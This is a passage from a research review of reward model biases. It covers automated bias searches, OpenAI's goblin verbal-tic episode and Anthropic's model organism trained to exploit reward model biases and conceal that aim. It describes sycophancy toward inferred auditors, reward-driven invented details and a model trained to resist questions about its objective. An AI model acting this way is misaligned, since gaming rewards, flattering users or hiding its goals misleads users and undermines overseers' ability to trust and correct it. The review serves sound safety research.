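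Dialect differs from politics because a text can change dialect and keep its meaning. A claim that is true in mainstream English is also true in AAL, so no fact about the world can justify scoring its accuracy differently. Even if AAL answers in some dataset were worse on average, using dialect as evidence of quality would penalise the good ones. The main doubt is whether rewriting a text in the other dialect preserves its meaning. Elle checked this with a text-embedding model and found similarities above 0.98 for sentences converted by rules and 0.92 for human rewrites, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

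### Adapting to the person asking

A score that changes with a stated identity isn't always biased, as the earlier example of nationality and visa advice showed. Kumar and colleagues write that prefix bias "is not inherently problematic". This issue doesn't arise in their test, because the identity belongs to the writer of the answer.

It does arise with dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), on training models to adapt to a user's variety of English, cites findings that chat models reply in "standard" English to speakers of other varieties and that language models erase features of South Asian English when they rewrite text. On this view, rewarding mainstream answers to AAL prompts overrides the user's own way of writing. But speakers may not want a machine to imitate them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy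 and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Speakers of the dialect should therefore decide whether models match it. Whatever they decide, models should understand prompts equally well in either variety, so the drop in accuracy is a fault.

Adapting to a user's politics can become sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking was described as a conservative Republican. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. On the paper's interpretation, the models adapt to whoever they infer is asking, and their default lean is partly a response to an imagined auditor. A simpler possible cause of the asymmetry is that a model that starts on the left has more room to move right.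 The critique applies less directly to TwinViews, where a reward model scores ready-made statements and the user's politics are unstated.

A model could reasonably explain a tax proposal to a conservative user in terms of that user's priorities. But the model would be wrong to change its account of what causes global warming, because the answer does not depend on who the user is. A reward model would have to distinguish these cases, and describing the user in the prompt may not be enough for it to do so. Elle prompted reward models to reflect a particular group's preferences and found no evidence that this overcame their existing social biases.

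## Automated searches for biases that nobody has named

The tests for dialect, pronouns and length all began with a feature that researchers already suspected. Such tests can measure a bias precisely, but they can't find one that nobody thought to check for. Few developers would test a reward model for creature words, as OpenAI eventually did, until creatures started appearing in their chatbot's answers. The exhaustive token search that found "love" and "freedom" doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular bias first, but it covers only one-token answers.

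Four methods published in 2026 search more widely by having a language model propose the features. Two test each proposal by editing answers and checking whether the score changes. The other two look for descriptions that predict which answer is preferred.

### Proposing attributes and testing them by editing

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for attributes that a reward model likes and a judge dislikes. (This is a different group from the one that built the causal reward model.) An attribute A is a short description of a textual feature. From counterfactual pairs, the researchers calculate two quantities:

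R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, with ties counting as half.

A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model used in place of people because human judgements are expensive.

The inputs are a reward model, a judge and a set of prompts on one topic, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories. Searching topic by topic makes sense because a reward model's preferences can depend on the request. The model in this study, Skywork-V2-8B, then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. It gave lists a bonus of 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides, but only 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts. The search has four steps:

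1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for faults. They also don't mention reward models, because it might then list biases it had read about.
3. Another language model adds each attribute to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the two versions.
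4. The search keeps the 16 attributes that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A), generates four variations of each and returns to step 3. After five rounds it has tried 320 attributes.

To pass, an attribute must meet both conditions on new prompts, with statistically significant results pooled over three rewriting models from different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and keep only the attributes they consider undesirable. In a final test on unseen prompts, the effect must appear with at least two of the three rewriting models.

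Seventeen attributes from 7 of the 20 topics reached the final test, and ten passed. The ranges below cover the three rewriters:

| Topic | Attribute | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on politics | Three spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, without a source | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously from conversations | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
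| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |

No list of suspected biases would include triple spacing. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typing error. The search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then doubled words, and then extra spaces, which raised it. The effect of triple spacing depends heavily on the topic. It was clearly positive in 11 of the 20 topics and clearly negative in 7, with a loss of 3.68 points for workplace emails. The average over all topics is only 0.07 points, so a test on mixed prompts could easily have missed the bias.

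The invented quotations led Wang and colleagues to write a broader attribute by hand, the use of specific false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93 per cent win rate on the Bradley-Terry scale, but the judge preferred the result in only 16 per cent of pairs.

Invented details are probably a greater danger than triple spacing in a trained policy. Triple spacing appeared in almost none of the sampled answers, so it would still be rare after training at β = 0.5 multiplied its odds by about 11. Language models do invent details, however, and if a reference model did so in 5 per cent of its answers about made-up events, the same calculation would give 89 per cent after training. This is only an illustration, as the researchers did not train a policy.

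Some of the measured effects depend on which model makes the edits. Writing ideas for TikTok videos in long paragraphs raised the reward model's score by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but by only 0.27 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. That attribute failed the final test. Two of the ten attributes that passed are also doubtful. They are encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory and a description of mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. For both, only GPT-5-mini's edits raised the score and also made the judge prefer the unedited response. They still passed because the study tests the reward model and the judge separately, and each test can rely on a different pair of editing models.

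### Do repeated rounds help, and what does the search miss?

A simpler alternative is best-of-N search, which proposes all 320 attributes at once and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues compared it with a search that ran three rounds of eight variations and one that ran five rounds of four. The five-round search seemed to find the most biases and the strongest ones, and best-of-N did worst. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed, so the ranking is tentative.

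They also planted biases to see whether the search would find them. For each of three features (an opening such as "Sure", section headings and lists), they raised the reward model's score for answers with the feature, lowered the judge's by the same amount and added random noise to both. The language model in step 2 often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than these changes. This may be because the features were easy to guess, since a language model might mention lists and "Sure" without any evidence from the scores.

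The success rate was much higher when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many lacked it than when nearly all or nearly none had it. Triple spacing would therefore have been hard to propose in the first round, which is a reason to expect later rounds to help. The planted-bias experiment covers only step 2, with ten attempts per setting, so it doesn't measure how many biases the whole search misses.

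### Explanations that must pass two edits

Instead of starting from a topic, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from individual decisions. They train a small language model, the explainer, to describe why a reward model scored one answer above another. Its inputs are the prompt and the two answers, and its output is a few short explanations, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Training has four steps:

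1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. A language model adds the described feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reward model scores both edited versions.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to favour explanations that passed the test over those that failed.

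An explanation passes only if adding the feature it names raises the score and removing that feature lowers the score. The researchers ran this test on three reward models with three explainers. After training, 38 to 48 per cent of the explanations for unseen pairs passed, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 to 23 per cent for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations failed, so anyone using them would need to repeat the edits to check each one.

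The test considers only the direction of each change, not its size. If an irrelevant edit moved scores up and down at random, it would pass in both directions about a quarter of the time. The edits can also change things the explanation doesn't cover. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one low-scoring answer gave a muddled account of whether cattle have wings. To make it answer "directly", the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. That sentence is also the correct answer, so the gain may have come from correctness as much as from directness.

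Many explanations that pass describe good qualities, such as clear steps. To find biases, He and colleagues examined 50 pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had chosen the answer that people rejected. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the results. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this left six biases:

- padding
- polished vocabulary
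- repeating the user's details
- adding neighbouring topics
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Preferences for decisive wording and for statements of uncertainty seem to conflict. Both features could raise scores in different contexts, but 50 pairs are too few to show how general either preference is.

### Using the discovered biases to retrain

He and colleagues next used these biases to build new training data. GPT-4o inserted each bias into rejected answers, and the researchers mixed the resulting pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. To separate the effect of the targeted pairs from that of extra training, they also trained a control on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general ability:

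| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
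| Skywork-V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of the total gain on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added about 5 points for FsfairX and 4 for RM-Mistral-7B. They added almost nothing for the Skywork model, which started with higher scores.

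The new pairs show the bias only in the rejected answer, like the counterfactual data that Bharadwaj and colleagues used against jargon and vagueness, so training on them can overcorrect in the same way. Overcorrecting for statements of uncertainty could do harm, because a reward model might start to penalize honest caveats. Because they trained no policies, He and colleagues couldn't observe such an effect.

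### Writing a rubric that predicts the choices

Sodhi and colleagues summarise a whole reward model as one written rubric. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric that lets a language-model judge reproduce the reward model's choices. It uses prompts with two answers each, and the reward model's probability that the first answer is better. In each round, a language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge applies each one to the pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the rubrics that agree more closely with the reward model more likely, and notes on what worked go into the next round's prompt.

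Agreement depends on the KL divergence between the reward model's probability for the first answer, p, and the judge's, q:

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If p is 0.9, a rubric that leads the judge to 0.8 has a divergence of 0.04, while one that leads it to 0.3 has a divergence of 0.79. The method has no cutoff score. The researchers read the best-scoring rubrics and check their accuracy on held-out pairs.

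For the reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubric predicts only about 76 per cent of the choices correctly. Sodhi and colleagues give no figure for the same judge without a rubric, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the rubric.

The ordinary users' rubric suggested that the reward model penalises caution when a user invites a guess, as well as favouring confidence and acceptance of the user's premises. The experts' rubric penalised false claims of having done something, such as "email sent", but tolerated an answer in the wrong language if it read naturally. The researchers also studied a reward model for web pages. Its rubric ranked content, layout and typography above working controls, and the reward model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

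Sodhi and colleagues warn that the ordinary users' preferences could teach a policy to confidently produce whatever the user requests and to hide more invented content. They infer this from the rubric, without training a policy. They also say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric would remove the behaviour from a policy trained on the edited rubric.

A rubric's form may reveal less about the reward model than its content does. Early rubrics for the expert data contained many caps and overriding rules. Later rubrics omitted most of these and predicted better, perhaps because they were easier for the judge to apply.

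### Surface patterns as lines of code

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) express each candidate feature as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They designed the method mainly for text classifiers but also applied its first half to RewardBench 2.

GPT-4o reads a set of labelled texts in batches, with the labels hidden, and proposes surface patterns and code to detect each one. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the pattern's description. The program then runs every pattern on all the texts and calculates an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, both in the first part of the data and in a part held back for checking. Further filters remove patterns that are too common or predict too little.

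In RewardBench 2, the labels are "chosen" and "rejected", and the patterns varied by subset:

- In Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting marked the rejected answers.
- In Factuality, the main pattern was the use of headings, and in Math it was a teacherly opening.
- In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every answer that matched the pattern was a chosen one.
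- In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed.

These patterns come from a benchmark, and the experiment included no reward model. They show how a reward model could gain points without judging quality, for instance by favouring any response that apologises in the Safety subset. But refusing a harmful request is often the right answer, so the strongest pattern may largely reflect what the benchmark was meant to measure.

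### Cause, correlation and what words leave out

For text classifiers, the second half of UNMASK tests whether a model uses a pattern. It edits the pattern out while preserving the correct label, and counts the pattern as used only if the model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points. The results show that a high odds ratio does not establish that a model uses the pattern. In a dataset of paired sentences, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed this test for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, although with only 27 edited examples the test could have missed a real effect. BERT relied on three other patterns that RoBERTa did not use. In film reviews, words of praise and criticism had odds ratios of about 5, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

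A reward model trained on biased data may likewise ignore some of the available shortcuts. The four methods therefore support different conclusions about the reward model, and they also differ in who judges a feature to be bad:

| Method | Evidence about the reward model | Who decides what is undesirable | What it struggles to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Causal, if the edits are clean | Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the researchers | Features that need extensive rewriting |
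| He and colleagues | Causal, if the edits are clean | Human preference labels, then GPT-5.5 | Features that no small edit can add or remove |
| Sodhi and colleagues | Correlation | People who read the rubric | Preferences that change with the type of request |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | None directly, only patterns in preference data | GPT-4o, when it proposes "superficial" patterns | Topics, styles and meanings |

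The limit on code is serious for concept bias because a line of code can look for "burger" and "steak" but not for food in general. Masking had the same weakness in the review experiments. Descriptions in ordinary language can cover food, agreement or flattery, but they can also be too narrow. For example, Wang and colleagues' search produced a description of unsourced quotations, which the researchers had to recognise as a special case of invented content.

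Some biases may have no useful description. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate with how predictable a text is to particular language models. No short instruction would let an editor add that property to an answer without changing anything else, and a reader might not notice it in a list of examples. A search that relies on written descriptions would probably miss it.

### When the judge shares the bias

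A search can also miss a bias that is easy to describe if the judge shares it. When the reward model and the judge both favor an attribute, J(A) rises above 0.5 and Wang and colleagues' search discards the attribute. This risk is clearest for sycophancy, because the three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did. A search with such a judge could count sycophancy as a merit and fail to report it as a bias.

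Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than those three models, does judge some flattery unfavorably. This included praise for conspiracy believers' "responsible skepticism", which became one of the ten confirmed biases. But the search confirmed no biases for users who wanted feedback on their own writing or firmly believed a misconception, though both situations invite flattery. The results don't show whether the reward model has no strong bias there, the search missed it, or the judge shares it.

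The search also discards biases that the judge is neutral about. Ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points, but the phrase failed the final test because the judge had no preference. Rewarding words that add nothing is still a clear case of concept bias. Relying on the judge's dislike can also flag behavior that some developers might want. For example, the study counts suggesting professional help to a distressed user as a bias.

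Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned. As a safeguard, they read the final attributes themselves and publish sample pairs for readers to check. This can remove false alarms but can't recover attributes that the judge has already excluded. They did not repeat the search with a second judge. The planted biases don't test this problem either, because the researchers deliberately gave the judge the opposite bias.

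He and colleagues are less exposed, because they rely on human labels to identify the reward model's mistakes. But their method misses any bias that the annotators share with the reward model. If both favour agreement, they choose the same answer, and the method doesn't count the pair as a mistake. The researchers also use language models for much of the remaining work. GPT-5.5 filters the candidates, and GPT-4o inserts the biases and, in a separate call, checks that the chosen answer is still better. Two models rated the quality of the edits, but both came from OpenAI, and neither rated whether a feature was undesirable.

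ARGO's rubric could omit a bias that the reward model and the judge share. If both favour long answers, for example, the judge will match the reward model's choices without instructions about length, so the best rubric doesn't have to mention length. Sodhi and colleagues describe no check for this. Testing the judge for known biases without giving it a rubric would show which ones it already has.

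Ravuru and Srivastava don't use a judge of answer quality on preference data, so a judge's own preferences can't hide a correlation there. They do need a language model to check that edits preserve the correct label, and they chose one from a different family than the model that writes the edits. The checker agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3 per cent of deliberately ambiguous examples. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the label. These checks cover sentence pairs and toxic comments but not preference data.

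Adding more judges may not solve the problem. The three that favoured sycophancy came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a majority vote among them would have favoured it too. Researchers could instead rank attributes by R(A) alone and have people read those with the largest effects. This would avoid the calls to the judge, which were the main cost of Wang and colleagues' search, but people would have to sort through many attributes that should be rewarded.

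## Goblins in ChatGPT: how a reward for playfulness became a habit

Most of the experiments described so far began with a bias that researchers had planted or suspected, and many stopped before training a policy. In the goblin case, OpenAI noticed a habit in its released models and traced it to a reward. The main source is OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

### From creature words to a reward signal

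After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

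A larger rise came a few months later with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which worked partly through a system prompt, and the increase differed greatly between personalities. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* give these figures from OpenAI's chart of the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Factor |
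|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | slight decrease | below 1 |

The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was 26.7 times the overall average (66.7/2.5), while the rate for all other responses was 0.34 times the average (33.3/97.5). Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under "Nerdy" as elsewhere.

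Part of this difference came from the prompt, which included instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Users who pick a nerdy personality may also ask more often about games and fantasy. Neither explanation accounts for a fortyfold rise between two versions of the model, unless the prompt or the users changed a great deal in the same months. OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit.

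To test this, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because the outputs can differ in other ways. Suppose half of all answers are playful, and goblins appear in 2 per cent of the playful answers and 0.2 per cent of the plain ones. A scorer that ignores goblins but gives playful answers one extra point would still score the goblin answers 0.41 points higher on average than the others, because 91 per cent of the goblin answers are playful.

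This indirect route can explain only a limited increase. If training in the example made every answer playful, the share with goblins would rise only from 1.1 to 2 per cent. A fortyfold rise would require playful answers to have been rare beforehand, which is unlikely under a prompt that asks for them. The size of the increase suggests that the scorer rated creature metaphors above other kinds of playfulness, or that something else in training multiplied the effect. OpenAI could have tested the first possibility by replacing the goblins in a set of answers with equally playful images and scoring both versions, but it does not report doing so.

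### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

The personality reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

The formula for the ideal policy treats each prompt separately, so the personality reward should not make the policy mention goblins more often than the reference model does on prompts where that reward is absent. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. For example, let the log-odds of a goblin be b + n with the Nerdy prompt and b without it. Training on Nerdy examples alone changes b and n by equal amounts, since both contribute equally to the output. If the odds under the Nerdy prompt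 rise by a factor of 40, half of the increase in log-odds comes from b, and the odds without the prompt rise by the square root of 40, or about 6. The two rates would rise in nearly the same proportion only if almost all of the change were in b.

The figures from released models show much weaker transfer than the training curves. Mentions rose about fortyfold under "Nerdy" but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, but the training curves track samples taken during training, while the later figures compare real conversations with two finished models. Other stages of training may also have suppressed the habit for some prompts.

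Its explanation also includes a second way for the habit to spread, through the reuse of the model's own outputs as training data. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts, which are the answers that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
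5. The model becomes more likely to produce the tic.

In the fourth step, supervised fine-tuning, training on examples that mention goblins makes the model more likely to mention them, whether or not any scorer still rewards this. If the examples include ordinary prompts, the model also learns to use the word in response to those.

The loop can also compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a goblin by 4, and the next model learns to imitate the results before going through the same training. A word that starts in 1 of every 10,000 answers would appear in about 4, then 16, then 63. The penalty for moving away from the reference model wouldn't prevent this, because each new run starts from a reference model that already has the habit. OpenAI has not published how much each step contributed. Its direct evidence for the loop is a search of the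 fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also led to other tic words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

Other developers have seen something like the second and third steps. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens in a model's written reasoning. The bursts mostly didn't affect the text that followed, so some of these answers still earned a reward, which the developers found was likely to reinforce the bursts. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), story-writing models trained directly on a self-verification signal inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories. Both cases support the claim that reinforcement learning can spread a fragment of text that nobody asked for. But both involve gibberish, and neither shows a habit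 spreading from one kind of prompt to another.

### The fixes and the later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Most of such a drop could have happened without any change to the model. If former Nerdy users had begun to get goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent. The drop confirms that the Nerdy prompt brought out the habit, but it is not evidence about where the habit came from.

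The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. These two measures address the first and fourth steps of the loop. A word filter has the same weakness as masking in the review experiments, since it can miss creatures that aren't on its list. It may also delete fairy tales and other texts in which goblins belong.

Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins at a higher rate than GPT-5.4. This is the strongest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animal or creature unless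 it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in Codex's prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid that doesn't fix the root cause. That is right for GPT-5.5, because an instruction changes the model's output but not its parameters, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction. The changes to the reward and the data matter more for models trained afterwards.

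It is unclear whether those changes worked, because no count of creature words in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 appears to be public. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in any of the newest models. In September, OpenAI published a note on the wording of two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. The note addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but it contains only aims and selected examples, with no rate for any tic.

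Wu and colleagues propose two measures that would help here: the share of responses in which a pattern occurs, and the share in which it occurs and a reader judges it unnecessary. For "frog", the second share would be far lower than the first. For "goblin" under GPT-5.4, the two were probably closer, but OpenAI's percentages don't separate out unnecessary uses. They count every use of the word, including in answers to people who asked about goblins.

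### How strong is the evidence?

Nearly all of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the only one with the training records. It reports relative changes without absolute rates, so a rise of 175 per cent could mean going from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand. Only the second would probably annoy many people. The 76.2 per cent figure doesn't show how much higher the goblin answers scored, which could have been by only a little. Even a bonus of 0.37 points would multiply the odds of such an answer by 40 at β = 0.1, under the formula for the ideal policy.

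OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the scores; its post mentions only a "reward signal". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators, and Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that human feedback was the likely source. The scorer might have been a reward model trained on people's choices, in which case the annotators may have enjoyed goblins. It might also have been a language model that judged answers against a description of the personality, and the wording about playfulness and strangeness could have accidentally favoured creatures. Developers could quickly rewrite a description, but they would need new comparisons to correct a preference learned by a reward model.

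The inference about transfer rests on two curves that rose together. They could also have risen together if something else in training had made goblins more common everywhere, such as fine-tuning data that already contained them. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would separate these explanations. OpenAI reports no such run, probably because training a model of this size is expensive, although a smaller model might have been enough. The audit makes the reward a plausible cause, and OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

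Outsiders have confirmed the habit but not its cause. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, posted a plot of creature words in the answers GPT models gave on its site, where no instruction suppressed them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, reports an hour of small tests in which goblins mostly did not appear. The post asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins, once each in ten attempts. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did.

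The author took these results as evidence against a cause in preference training, then added a link to OpenAI's post, which pointed to such a cause. The tests were too small to show much. If ten attempts produce no goblin, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Most of the tests also involved single-word answers, whereas the habit concerned metaphors in longer answers. One reader replied that GPT-5.5 had mentioned goblins in every other turn of a conversation after being told to use wry humour.

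Despite these gaps, the case adds evidence from a product with a very large number of users. The laboratory studies that trained policies mostly used small models with few users. In ChatGPT, a reward for one personality, which accounted for a fortieth of the traffic, apparently changed the product even for users who had never selected that personality. The GPT-4o update of 2025 had also changed a deployed model, but its feedback signal was not confined to one personality.

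The case also shows how late developers can discover such a fault. Riedl notes that companies commit a data centre to a training run for months and may discover an unwanted behaviour only at the end. OpenAI saw the first signs in November but did not find the cause in time to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour, but does not say whether they include ARGO, its method for summarising a reward model as a written rubric.

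### A habit or a goal?

Some commentators see the goblins as a small version of the paperclip problem, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible ends up converting everything it can reach into paperclips. On this reading, the goblins illustrate an early part of the argument that needs no superintelligence. Developers reward a narrow target, the model learns a shortcut to it, and the shortcut persists in situations where nobody rewarded it. This can happen through ordinary parameter updates, without any planning by the model. Critics usually attack the later part of the story, in which the AI gains control. The economist Joshua Gans, for example, has argued that an AI would need to build a more powerful successor to gain that much control, and would hold back because it couldn't be sure of controlling the successor.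 That objection doesn't address the earlier part, on the commentators' reading.

A verbal habit differs from a goal because a system with a goal adapts its behaviour to reach it. If one route is blocked, it tries another, and it gives up other things to succeed. A paperclip maximiser would do this to make paperclips, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT steered conversations towards goblins or found ways to mention them despite the instruction in Codex.

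The small tests suggest that the models had no settled opinion of goblins. When *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt, which told it not to mention goblins. Forced one-word answers are a crude test, but a model that valued goblins in any ordinary sense should not reverse its answer so completely.

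If "values" broadly means stable tendencies in what a model says and favours, the goblin habit is a borderline case. The tendency to say "goblin" was stable in that it lasted through several versions of the model and appeared under different prompts, but there is little sign that the models favoured goblins as an outcome. If persistent wording were enough to make a habit a value, every overused word would be a value, and the term would no longer distinguish a taste for certain metaphors from a preference for honesty over kindness.

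The goblins therefore support the paperclip argument's account of how an unintended behaviour can arise and spread, but not its claim that a system would pursue that behaviour at the expense of everything else. The account is still a practical concern because harmful behaviours could spread in the same way. If a reward favoured flattery or invented details in one setting, the model could start producing them in others, and they would be harder to find than goblins because searching for a single word wouldn't reveal them.

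Northeastern Global News and Mother Jones both compare the goblins with an episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Grok episode was far more serious, and xAI blamed it on an employee's unauthorised modification. If that is correct, it is not an example of a reward's effect spreading beyond its intended setting.

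## A model trained to pursue the known biases of reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic deliberately trained a model that comes closer to having a goal than ChatGPT, whose goblins looked like a habit. They taught a version of Claude that reward models have certain biases and trained it to act on most of them. It also acted on others it had only read about. The researchers then trained it to hide what it was doing and had other researchers try to discover it.

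### How the researchers built the model

The 52 biases were fictional. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples. Reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and Python code with camelCase variable names, although Python programmers normally use snake_case. Other biases involve leaving something out, such as advice to see a doctor.

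Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the model with its training data. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have given a known fault in order to study it.) Both versions went through three stages:

1. The model trained on documents about the 52 biases, which gave it information about what reward models supposedly favour. The documents refer to an invented Oxford study.
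2. It trained on conversations in which the assistant applied the biases. Anthropic used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the replication used direct preference optimization.
3. It trained to resist questions about its aim. This also served the aim, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in RLHF.

Both studies left five biases out of the second stage, so the model learned about them only from the documents. The replication trained on 46 others, and the remaining one is the bias about admitting flaws.

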